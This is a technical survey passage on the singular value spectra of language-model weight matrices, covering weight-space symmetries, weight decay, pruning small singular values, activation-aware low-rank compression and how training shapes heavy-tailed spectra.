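We can also rotate the whole residual stream. We choose an orthogonal matrix T (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), then multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by T on the left and every matrix that reads from it by Tᵀ on the right. The embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding must share the same T, as *ARO* (2026) points out, because every layer adds to the same vector.

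RMSNorm allows this because it divides the vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length, but we have to fold in the gains first, since they scale each entry separately. Some older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and so treats one direction differently from the rest. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to absorb that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

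Applying a rotation T to a writing matrix USVᵀ gives (TU)SVᵀ, which has the same singular values but rotated left singular vectors. In a reading matrix, the right singular vectors rotate instead. The individual entries of these vectors therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Angles between directions in the stream stay the same because all the directions rotate together, so we can still measure how closely the direction one layer writes matches the direction a later layer reads. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to prepare models for 4-bit arithmetic.

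### Same spectrum, different function

The reverse can also happen, with two matrices having identical spectra and doing completely different things. Suppose we keep the singular values of W and replace its singular vectors with random ones, giving a matrix W′. The squared error is

‖W − W′‖² = 2‖W‖² − 2⟨W, W′⟩

where ⟨W, W′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. That sum averages zero over random choices of the vectors, so the average squared error is 2‖W‖², twice the error from replacing W with zeros.

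For a whole model, the simplest example is shuffling the rows of the unembedding matrix. This keeps every singular value and every right singular vector, but it assigns each token's score to some other token, so the model would output gibberish.

In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) took an instruction-tuned mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and replaced only the right singular vectors of all its attention matrices with those from the base model. They kept the singular values and left singular vectors. Accuracy fell from 85% to 0% on a set of school maths problems, and also fell to 0% on three other benchmarks.

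Accuracy could have dropped even if fine-tuning had barely changed the matrices. Slight fine-tuning can mix singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal, and SVD software chooses the sign of each left-right pair arbitrarily. The swap therefore probably joined many left and right vectors that did not belong together. When He and Cao rotated the base model's vectors to match the left vectors, accuracy returned to 84.5%.

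The singular values matter too. He and Cao also kept all the singular vectors in the transformer layers and replaced the singular values with rescaled ones from a model with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Accuracy was again 0% on all four benchmarks.

### Which quantities are well defined?

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose that if a quantity changes when we rewrite the weights without changing the function the model computes, it is a property of those particular weights and not of the function.

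Under this rule, the spectra of W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V for each head describe the function once we fold in the gains, while the spectrum of W_Q alone does not. With rotary encoding, we need the whole family W_QᵀR(τ)W_K. The plain product W_QᵀW_K is exact only at distance zero, when a token attends to itself, but it is a good approximation at short distances for the pairs that rotate slowly. In a feed-forward block, the length of row j of W_up times the length of column j of W_down is well defined.

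Yao and colleagues apply the same rule to measurements of the keys themselves. KeyDiff saves memory by comparing the directions of stored keys and deleting some of them, so it could delete different tokens in two equivalent models.

We can also weight a matrix by the inputs it receives. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over a layer's inputs x. The squared singular values of WC^(1/2) are the eigenvalues of WCWᵀ, which is the average of the same product for the outputs Wx. They therefore stay the same if we rewrite the inputs and adjust W to compensate. The shape of this weighted spectrum is well defined for the attention output and down matrices, because their outputs can only rotate or change in overall scale. It is also well defined for the gate matrix. It is not well defined for the query, key, value and up matrices, because we can still distort their outputs and correct for it in the next matrix.

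A test of whether a measure stays the same can also be too easy. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a signature that stayed the same in three 7-billion-parameter models after rescaling the attention matrices and reordering the hidden units. But the rescaling multiplied each whole attention matrix by one number, which doesn't change its stable rank or effective rank, and reordering the units doesn't change the singular values. Rescaling individual feed-forward rows would be a harder test.

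### Training does not choose at random

One objection is that trained weights are not a random pick from the set of equivalent models, because weight decay pushes them towards the version with the smallest total squared size. In the 2 by 2 example, the distorted query and key matrices have a total squared size of 200.02, compared with 4 for the two identity matrices.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, worked out what this does to the spectra. Treat weight decay as a penalty of (λ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) added to the loss, and suppose training follows the gradient in tiny steps. If G is the gradient of the original loss with respect to the product W_QᵀW_K, the two matrices change at the rates

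dW_Q/dt = −W_K Gᵀ − λW_Q  and  dW_K/dt = −W_Q G − λW_K

We can use these to find the rates of change of W_Q W_Qᵀ and W_K W_Kᵀ. Both contain the same terms in G, which cancel when we subtract one from the other:

d/dt (W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ) = −2λ(W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ)

The difference shrinks as e^(−2λt), whatever the training data. Weight decay shrinks the variance of the starting weights at the same rate.

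Once the difference is zero, W_Q and W_K have the same singular values, and we can choose the same left singular vectors for both. We can then write W_Q = ODUᵀ and W_K = ODVᵀ, so W_QᵀW_K = UD²Vᵀ. The singular values of each factor are the square roots of those of the product. In a balanced model, we can therefore find the product's spectrum, which is well defined, by squaring the singular values of W_Q.

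Balancing also changes how weight decay affects the product. The penalty becomes λ times the sum of the product's singular values, which can remove weak directions. Kobayashi and colleagues show this in a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Weight decay reduces a singular value s of the product to s − λ, or to zero if s is below λ. With λ = 0.4, singular values of 1, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. In a network with a single matrix, the same decay would divide all three by 1.4 and remove none.

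The size of this effect in language models depends on the set-up. In a 125-million-parameter model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.1 noticeably reduced the rank of the attention products. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) used a more modern set-up and found that these products were still near full rank at 0.1, and that roughly halving the rank of the query-key product required a decay of 1.0.

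The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so the terms in G no longer cancel exactly. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small transformer with AdamW, the difference still vanished, and it vanished faster with stronger weight decay. They also found that most rows of the query matrices in Llama 2 7B had nearly the same length as the matching rows of the key matrices. Random starting matrices of that shape would also match to within a few per cent, so the training runs are better evidence that weight decay is responsible. Kim's results also suggest that real models are close to balanced, because balancing the sizes of the paired matrices in eight public models required scale factors only between 0.837 and 1.077.

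With rotary encoding, the same calculation shows only that the total squared length of each pair of query rows equals that of the matching key rows, so the square-root relation need not hold. If several query heads share a key head, the total for the key head equals the sum over its query heads. In feed-forward blocks, weight decay makes each row of W_up as long as the matching column of W_down. Many training set-ups exempt the normalisation gains from weight decay, so the gains are not balanced in this way, and folding them into the weights before comparing models is safer.

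A spectrum can also record how a model was trained. Setting λ to zero in the derivation shows that, without weight decay, the initial imbalance between W_Q and W_K never disappears, even though it doesn't affect the scores. Later training can leave traces too. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *ISO* that supervised fine-tuning changed singular values far more than reinforcement learning did. Yao and colleagues accept that such measurements are facts about the particular weights measured, but they argue that researchers need to show that a result holds across training runs with different random seeds before drawing a more general conclusion.

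## Which parts of a trained weight matrix does the model use?

A spectrum ranks the pieces of a matrix by strength, but how much a piece matters also depends on the inputs. Researchers test which pieces a model relies on by deleting some of them and running the model again. The results only partly follow the ranking. In some matrices, the weakest pieces matter more than those in the middle, and deleting most of a matrix can raise a model's score on certain tests.

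### Outliers at both ends

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the Marchenko–Pastur noise baseline with the weight matrices of the language models BERT (an older model that fills in missing words), Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention output matrices, which stayed close to the baseline. The key and value matrices of Pythia and Llama also had clear outliers. The paper set the noise level from each matrix's own variance, so it could have missed a learned component spread evenly over all directions.

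In the middle layers they examined, Staats and colleagues found singular values below the range expected from noise in Llama's key, value, gate and up matrices, BERT's up matrix, and both of Pythia's feed-forward matrices. Only matrices that aren't square can have such low outliers, because the noise range of a square matrix extends down to zero.

To check whether the outliers reflected the data, they compared each matrix's right singular vectors with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of its inputs. For each singular vector, they recorded the largest dot product with any eigenvector. In BERT's up matrix, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and dropped considerably in between. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a largest overlap of only about 0.12. The attention output matrix in Pythia's tenth block had almost no overlap, but the pattern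 varied with depth. In block 15, the attention output matrix did overlap with the data at the top of its spectrum, and the down matrix no longer overlapped at the bottom.

A high overlap doesn't show that a piece matters, because the matching eigenvector could be one along which the inputs hardly vary. We can work out what a piece contributes. Deleting the piece with singular value σ and singular vectors u and v changes the output by σu(v·x), and the average squared length of that change is

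σ² vᵀCv

where C is again the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. A piece with a singular value of 0.3 contributes 9 if the inputs have a mean square of 100 along v. A piece five times as strong contributes only 2.25 if their mean square along its direction is 1.

Staats and colleagues suggest that training uses small singular values to weaken some directions relative to others. The 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how singular vectors with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones.

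### Deleting a tenth at a time

Staats and colleagues then sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups, from largest to smallest. For one type of matrix at a time, they set one group to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts text worse.

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values did steadily less damage. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the up and down matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. These are the Pythia matrices with outliers among their smallest singular values, so here comparing the spectrum with the noise baseline correctly identified pieces that ranking by size would discard first.

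The result for query and key matrices depends partly on how the weights are written, since we can change the singular values of W_Q without changing the model's output. The feed-forward result is more robust because Pythia's feed-forward blocks have no gate, so we cannot rescale the rows of the up matrix and compensate in the columns of the down matrix.

In another experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They deleted one tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the normal variation between five training runs, but deleting it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. Deleting the largest tenth reduced accuracy in both cases, and when done after fine-tuning, it brought accuracy close to the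 level of guessing. According to the 2025 version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values, but the order of the steps allows a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning can repair the damage from deleting these values only if the deletion comes first. A model might therefore depend on its small singular values all along and still give these results. One could separate the two explanations by deleting the components with small singular values after fine-tuning and then training a little more, or by undoing only the changes that fine-tuning made to those components. Their Pythia results also count against the idea that small singular values matter only after fine-tuning, because that model had not been fine-tuned.

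The effect may also depend on how long fine-tuning lasts. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small personal project, found that the smallest singular values of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, were critical early in fine-tuning but less so later.

### Layers that look random

Staats and colleagues found in small image classifiers that treating a noise-like matrix as unused can be badly wrong. The resemblance of the attention output matrices to noise, and how little deletions from them harm the model, therefore don't show that other noise-like matrices are unused.

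Researchers trained one network normally and another with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The frozen layers had learned nothing, so their spectra were pure noise. The normal network classified 53.5% of test images correctly and the partly frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values making up 80% of the total in the first two layers of each network. The normal network still classified 50% correctly, while the partly frozen one did no better than random guessing.

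Similarly, deleting the smallest 20% of singular values from three layers significantly reduced accuracy in a "lazy" network, whose weights had barely moved during training, but barely reduced it in a network that had learned normally.

A likely reason is that a random layer spreads information about the input over all its directions, and the later layers learn to use that particular mixture. A layer that has learned useful features concentrates them in a few strong directions, so removing the others does little harm. A matrix that matches the noise baseline may therefore be harder to compress than one with many outliers. The only evidence that Pythia's attention output matrices are less sensitive comes from deleting parts of them, and we could not have inferred this from their spectra.

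### When deletion improves accuracy

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reported in *The Truth is in There* that deleting small singular values can make a model more accurate. Their method, LASER, replaces a single weight matrix with a low-rank approximation. They tried many combinations of matrix and rank, kept the one that scored best on a fifth of the questions, and tested it on the rest.

GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, correctly answered 13.1% of the questions in CounterFact, a dataset about simple facts such as a person's native language. Reducing the rank of one matrix with LASER raised accuracy to 24.0%, and reducing matrices in several layers raised it to 29.2%. The best results came from reducing feed-forward matrices in the later layers, while reducing early layers usually did harm. For many datasets, the best choice kept less than a fifth of the full rank, according to *Distributional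 Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024).

Most of the other gains were smaller. Llama 2 7B rose from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact, while GPT-J fell slightly, from 19.6% to 19.5%, on HotPotQA, a harder question-answering set. One of the largest gains came in a task where the model chooses a person's gender from a short biography. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its average loss got worse, from 3.86 to 4.20. With only two candidate answers, a shift in their relative probabilities can change accuracy a lot, even if the right answer becomes less probable than before.

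To find the source of the CounterFact gains, Sharma and colleagues counted how often each fact appeared in GPT-J's training data, which is public. The facts that LASER recovered tended to be rare. On questions about these facts, the full model often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When the researchers reversed LASER and kept only the components with small singular values, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the components with large and small singular values produce conflicting answers, and that combining them results in a common word.

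*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* studied the same switch from generic words to an answer inferred from the context. It distinguished such inference from simple associations between words, and found that truncating feed-forward matrices favours inference over association. This would also explain why the matrices contain the parts that LASER deletes, since common words are often the right prediction in ordinary text.

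The search takes a lot of compute because each candidate requires a run over the whole dataset. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, found that only a few matrices need checking and that the gradients of the singular values identify them. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the gradient with respect to one singular value is uᵀGv. When it is positive, slightly reducing that singular value lowers the loss on the chosen examples. They use a single gradient step on 100 examples. However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and LASER makes large ones.

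### How far the two findings agree

Staats and colleagues attribute the conflict to fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that small singular values were essential, fine-tuned their models before truncating them, while Sharma and colleagues truncated theirs without fine-tuning. Both results make sense if small singular values become important during fine-tuning.

The BoolQ experiment doesn't establish that premise, so differences between the tests may be a better explanation. LASER changes one or a few matrices, chosen because the change helps on a particular task. Staats and colleagues deleted pieces from every layer at once without such selection. The tests also used different measures. Sharma and colleagues found that LASER raised GPT-J's perplexity on its own training data from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. So even the deletions that improved factual answers made the model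 slightly worse at predicting text in general, as Staats and colleagues would expect. The two sets of results are compatible, but nobody has shown that fine-tuning accounts for the difference.

Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning small singular values could undo alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. The concern is reasonable, but their evidence is BERT's accuracy on yes/no questions. They did not prune an aligned model and check its behaviour.

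### The break-even rank

LASER aims at accuracy, but the usual reason for truncating a matrix is to save memory. To store a matrix of rank r with m rows and n columns, we keep one factor of size m by r and another of size r by n. This takes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn, so it saves memory only if

r < mn/(m + n)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix, the break-even rank is 2,048, so discarding half of the singular values saves no space, and a 20% saving requires discarding 60% of them. For a 14,336 by 4,096 gate matrix, the break-even rank is about 3,185 out of 4,096. Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini point out in *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) that a matrix can take more space after losing a tenth of its singular values. In such cases, their method restores the original matrix.

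Even a square matrix of pure noise keeps about 89% of its squared size when truncated to the break-even rank, with a relative error of 33%. Truncating it further, to save 20% of the parameters, raises the error to 43%. Truncation is only worthwhile for a trained matrix if the error is much smaller, and many trained matrices don't have enough large outlying singular values for that.

The limit on r is looser for the memory a model uses while generating text. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. With a factored matrix, it can store the r numbers between the two factors for each token instead of the full output, which saves memory whenever r is smaller than the output width.

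### Compressing the outputs

Yu and Wu (2023) found that a network's features, meaning its activations, are low-rank but its weights are not. *Swift-SVD* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (Solgi, Madinei and colleagues, 2025) both start from this finding. If the inputs to a matrix vary mainly along a few hundred directions, its outputs do too, even if the matrix has full rank. A compression method can therefore ignore what the matrix does to inputs it never receives.

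This means choosing the low-rank matrix Ŵ to minimise the error in the outputs. Averaging over the inputs x gives

average of ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖² = ‖(W − Ŵ)C^(1/2)‖²

The right-hand side is an ordinary squared error between WC^(1/2) and ŴC^(1/2). If C^(1/2) has an inverse, ŴC^(1/2) can be any matrix of rank r or less, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies. The best choice is the truncated SVD of WC^(1/2), and multiplying by the inverse of C^(1/2) undoes the scaling:

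Ŵ = [WC^(1/2)]ᵣ C^(−1/2)

Here [ ]ᵣ means keeping the r strongest pieces. C is the activation covariance computed without subtracting the mean, because the mean also contributes to the outputs.

The matrix A from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), shows the difference. Its strong piece acts on inputs along (1, 1) and has a squared singular value of 45. Its weak piece acts on inputs along (1, −1) and has a squared singular value of 5. Suppose the inputs have a mean square of 1 along (1, 1) and 25 along (1, −1). Then C has rows (13, −12) and (−12, 13), and C^(1/2) has rows (3, −2) and (−2, 3). The product AC^(1/2) has rows (9, −6) and (2, 7), and its squared singular values are 125 for the direction (1, −1) and 45 for (1, 1).

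The order of the two pieces is now reversed. Plain SVD keeps the strong piece of A and loses 125/170, or 74%, of the average squared output. The activation-aware method keeps the leading piece of AC^(1/2), which has rows (7.5, −7.5) and (−2.5, 2.5). Undoing the scaling gives (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which is the weak piece of A. This piece has only 10% of the squared size of A, but keeping it alone loses only 26% of the average squared output. In a real layer, the directions of the inputs seldom line up with the singular vectors, so the matrix this method keeps is usually a blend of many pieces of the original.

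ASVD, an early method of this kind, uses a simpler scaling. It multiplies each column of W by a number that reflects how large the corresponding input entry tends to be. This helps when a few entries are much larger than the rest, but it ignores correlations between entries. In the example, both input entries have a mean square of 13, so ASVD would scale both columns equally and keep the wrong piece.

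SVD-LLM takes correlations into account. According to Solgi and colleagues, it replaces C^(1/2) with the Cholesky factor of C, a triangular matrix T with TTᵀ = C, and decomposes WT. Any T that satisfies this equation gives the same Ŵ. However, the Cholesky factorisation needs C to be positive definite, which it may not be when the activations have no component in some directions.

Qi and colleagues avoid the problem because the scaling cancels out of the answer. Let Uᵣ hold the r leading left singular vectors of WC^(1/2). Truncating that matrix is the same as multiplying it by UᵣUᵣᵀ, so

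Ŵ = UᵣUᵣᵀWC^(1/2)C^(−1/2) = UᵣUᵣᵀW

The columns of Uᵣ are also the leading eigenvectors of WCWᵀ, the average outer product of each output with itself. The best compression therefore projects the outputs onto their r strongest directions. No other rank-r matrix can do better, because its outputs also span at most r directions. Swift-SVD adds up these outer products token by token, then computes a single eigendecomposition that works for every rank. It took about a third as long as SVD-LLM to compress LLaMA 7B to three different sizes.

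*SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) instead learns scaling factors for the rows and columns by gradient descent on the output error. The learned scaling lowers the effective rank of the scaled matrix, and this drop closely tracks the drop in output error. But no learned scaling can beat the formula above on the data used to fit it, so any advantage on benchmarks must come from something else, such as how the method divides the ranks between layers or how well the result carries over to new text.

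### How much quality compression costs

The table shows some of the best perplexities on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The figures for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 include fine-tuning after compression. Perplexities from different experiments aren't directly comparable, so the change within each row is more informative than the perplexity itself.

| Model | Weights kept | Method | Perplexity before → after | Source |
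|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 80% | Swift-SVD | 5.68 → 7.84 | Qi and colleagues |
| LLaMA 7B | 60% | Swift-SVD | 5.68 → 13.29 | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | PGSVD | 5.11 → 7.38 | Solgi and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | PGSVD | 4.57 → 5.96 | Solgi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90% | ASVD+ | 7.21 → 8.26 | Lavrinovics and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75% | ASVD+ | 7.21 → 13.67 | Lavrinovics and colleagues |
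| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 50% | SVD-LLM | 7.21 → 39.83 | Lavrinovics and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | ASVD+ | 9.72 → 10.11 | Lavrinovics and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | SVD-LLM | 9.72 → 21.84 | Lavrinovics and colleagues |

Compression works far better when it accounts for the activations. FWSVD, which weights the matrix by gradients and ignores the activations, gave LLaMA 7B a perplexity of 1,727 with 80% of the weights kept. Methods that use the activations still degrade the model considerably. Swift-SVD reduced the same model's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks from 57% to 51% with 80% of the weights and to 44% with 60%. With 40% of the weights, the best method that Qi and colleagues compared had a perplexity of 46.

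Perplexity and accuracy don't always rank methods in the same order. With 75% of Llama 3.1's weights kept, SigmaScale had a worse perplexity than ASVD+ (18.48 against 13.67) but scored higher on all five benchmarks. With half kept, SigmaScale's perplexity rose to 138.63, far worse than for either of the other two methods.

The results also depend on the calibration text, which is used to measure the activations. Qi and colleagues kept 80% of LLaMA 7B's weights and tested the compressed model on WikiText. Its perplexity was 7.86 when they calibrated on WikiText and 11.33 when they calibrated on C4, a collection of web pages. When they kept 60% of the weights, the perplexities were 13.42 and 37.00. A method that minimises the average output error starts by discarding the directions that the calibration text seldom uses. Published figures that take calibration and test text from the same dataset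 therefore understate how much performance drops on other kinds of text.

A small output error in one layer can also cause large errors in later layers. Solgi and colleagues proved that, for small errors, the change in the model's loss is at most a weighted sum of the layers' output errors, where each weight reflects how much later layers can amplify the error. Qi and colleagues found that the layers with the most influence on the model tended to have outputs of low effective rank, so the layers that look easiest to compress are often those where errors do the most harm. When they divided the ranks among layers according to output error alone, LLaMA 7B's perplexity on C4 was 16.04, compared with 11.42 when every layer got an equal share. Combining output error with a measure of each layer's influence, and giving every layer at least half of an equal share, reduced it to 11.15.

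The main alternative for saving memory is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink LLaMA 7B from 12.6 GB to a little over 3 GB without deleting any directions, although rounding introduces errors. Low-rank compression to 40% still needs 5.3 GB and leaves the model predicting text very poorly. Lavrinovics and colleagues don't compare the two methods directly, but they note that low-rank factors run on ordinary hardware, while quantisation often needs special support. The methods can also be combined, since the entries of the low-rank factors can be rounded too.

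## How does training shape the spectrum of the weights?

Training starts from matrices of random numbers and ends with matrices whose strongest directions usually matter most to how the model works. We can see how this happens most easily in a network simple enough to follow each direction separately.

### One pattern at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, studied a network that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. The network has no nonlinear step such as SiLU, so a single matrix could compute the same function, but training two matrices proceeds differently from training one.

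Suppose the input entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. All the information about the task is then in one matrix, Σ, the sum of yxᵀ over the training examples, where y is the correct output for x. The SVD of Σ splits the data into patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength s. Gradient descent with tiny steps changes the weights at the rates

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)  and  τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

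where τ is one over the learning rate. If the starting weights line up with the patterns, they stay lined up, and each pattern develops independently. Let a be the strength with which W₁ passes a pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength with which W₂ passes it on to the output. Then

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

The difference a² − b² never changes, for the same reason that query and key matrices keep their initial imbalance when there is no weight decay. If the weights start small, a and b are therefore nearly equal throughout. The network's overall strength for the pattern is w = ab, and the product rule gives

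τ dw/dt = (a² + b²)(s − w) = 2w(s − w)

The weight w grows slowly while it is tiny, quickly in the middle, and slowly again as it approaches s. Solving the equation shows that w reaches half of s at time (τ/2s) ln(s/w₀ − 1), where w₀ is its starting value. The table shows three patterns that start from w₀ = 0.001.

| Pattern strength in the data, s | Time to half strength | w at time τ | w at time 2τ |
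|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04τ | 1.71 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.90τ | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 3.45τ | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The network learns the strongest pattern first because it has two matrices. With one matrix, the equation would be τ dw/dt = s − w, and every pattern would reach half strength at about 0.69τ. With two matrices, the gradient for each contains the other as a factor, so each pattern grows faster as it gets stronger.

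The singular values of W₁ are the values of a, which equal √w, so they rise one after another. If we stop training early, W₁ has only a few large singular values. If the hidden layer is too narrow for all the patterns, the network ends up with the best low-rank approximation to Σ, as in the Eckart–Young theorem.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 features generated from a branching hierarchy. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, even though their weights were not initially aligned with the patterns. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly, but the researchers expected this to depend on the task.

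### Gradients with one dominant direction

In the same network, the gradient for W₁ has singular values √w(s − w). At time τ these are 3.00, 0.45 and 0.09, so the strongest pattern accounts for 98% of the gradient's squared size. By time 2τ the network has finished learning that pattern, and the second accounts for most of it. The gradient is close to rank one at both times, although the data contain three patterns.

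In language models, low-rank gradients can also come from a large component that the inputs share. Each token contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, formed by multiplying an error vector by an input vector. If the inputs share a large component, the gradient contains a rank-one part made from that component and the sum of the error vectors, however many tokens there are. Magakyan and colleagues found that the averaged gradients of a 2.8-billion-parameter model had one singular value often ten or more times larger than the rest. The other singular values were small but not zero, and the same researchers' experiments with Muon, described below, show that training still needs many of the directions that correspond to them.

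A large step along a dominant direction can create an outlier in the spectrum of the weights. If the gradient's leading rank-one piece has strength g and the learning rate is η, one step adds a rank-one piece of strength ηg to the starting noise. This produces an outlier if ηg is above the detection threshold, which is 1 for square noise; otherwise the top of the spectrum stays where it was. Many small steps could add up to the same change, but a wide network can often fit its training data before its weights have moved that far.

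Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, showed the difference in a two-layer network with 1,500 hidden units. They trained it on 2,000 synthetic examples whose labels depended mainly on one direction in the 1,000-dimensional input.

| Training method | Learning rate | Final spectrum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5.0 | Same as at the start | 0.364 |
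| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 0.1 | Same as at the start | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22.0 | Bulk and one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |

The outlier appeared only above a certain learning rate, and its direction matched the hidden direction. The two networks whose spectra did not change had a higher test error than the 0.319 of a purely "lazy" model. The heavy-tailed network did best here, but Wang and colleagues concluded from their wider set of experiments that a heavy tail does not itself cause good performance on new data.

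### From noise to a heavy tail

A spectrum has a heavy tail when the density of its large eigenvalues falls slowly, roughly as a power law. If the density falls as λ⁻³, for example, the number of eigenvalues above λ falls as λ⁻², so a quarter as many lie above 2λ as above λ. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W, in many trained image classifiers. They sorted the spectra into five phases, plus a sixth that they regard as a failure of training.

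| Phase | Eigenvalues of WᵀW |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Fit the Marchenko–Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | A few lie just above the noise edge |
| Bulk and spikes | A few clear outliers, separate from the bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The bulk trails off instead of ending at a sharp edge |
| Heavy-tailed | No edge, and a roughly power-law decay |
| Rank collapse | One or a few huge values, with the rest close to zero |

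The weight spectra of small or old networks such as LeNet5 had a bulk with a few outliers, while those of AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network examined had heavy tails. A heavy-tailed spectrum has no natural boundary between signal and noise, so cut-offs based on a noise edge are no longer justified.

Martin and Mahoney moved a network through the phases by changing its batch size. They trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. As they reduced the batch size from 500 to 2, the spectra of the network's fully connected layers changed continuously from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose. To produce rank collapse, they had to add an extreme penalty on the size of the weights.

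Smaller batches make each gradient noisier, but they also allow more updates. In one pass through the data, a batch size of 2 gives 250 times as many updates as a batch size of 500, so the weights can move much further from their starting values. The experiment therefore shows that batch size controls the spectrum, but not whether the cause is the noisier gradients or the greater distance the weights move. Wang and colleagues got the same kinds of spectra by changing the learning rate and the optimiser.

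Martin and Mahoney speculated that all large, well-trained networks would have heavy-tailed weights, but Staats and colleagues found that the attention output matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama stay close to the noise baseline. Whether the tail's exponent, alpha, measures a model's quality is a separate question.

### Where heavy tails might come from

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) argues against three simple explanations for the heavy-tailed spectra of trained weight matrices. The first is that a few huge entries produce the heavy tail, but the entries of trained weight matrices are not heavy-tailed. The second is repeated random multiplication, which can occur when training is close to unstable. The same objection applies, because the versions that theorists have analysed also produce heavy-tailed entries. The third is that the weights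 inherit a power law from the data, but then different architectures trained on the same data should have similar exponents, and they don't.

One model varies how strongly eigenvalues repel each other. In a pure-noise matrix the eigenvectors can point anywhere, and this freedom makes closely spaced eigenvalues unlikely. Training restricts the eigenvectors, which in the model weakens the repulsion and makes the tail heavier. Correlations in the data and less randomness late in training have the same effect. For weight matrices, the model predicts a power law that eventually gives way to an exponential cut-off.

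Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the model on three image classifiers, VGG11, ResNet 9 and ResNet 18, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They fitted the predicted curve to the smallest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares how the network's outputs for different inputs respond to changes in the weights. This is at best indirect support for an explanation of the largest eigenvalues of weight matrices. Weaker repulsion should also produce more small gaps between neighbouring singular values, but Thamm and colleagues found no such excess in trained image classifiers. The model may therefore describe the overall shape of a spectrum better than its fine detail.

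Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, instead derived an equation for how each singular value σₖ of an m by n matrix moves during SGD:

dσₖ = [−η uₖᵀGvₖ + ηD((m − n + 1)/(2σₖ) + Σ σₖ/(σₖ² − σⱼ²))] dt + √(2ηD) dβₖ

Here G is the gradient, D is the strength of the noise from sampling batches, and the sum runs over all the other singular values σⱼ. The first term is the systematic effect of the gradient, the sum is the repulsion, and the last term is random noise. For singular values of 1 and 1.1, the repulsion pushes the larger one up with a force of 5.2 and the smaller one down with a force of 4.8. For values of 1 and 2, the forces are only 0.67 and 0.33.

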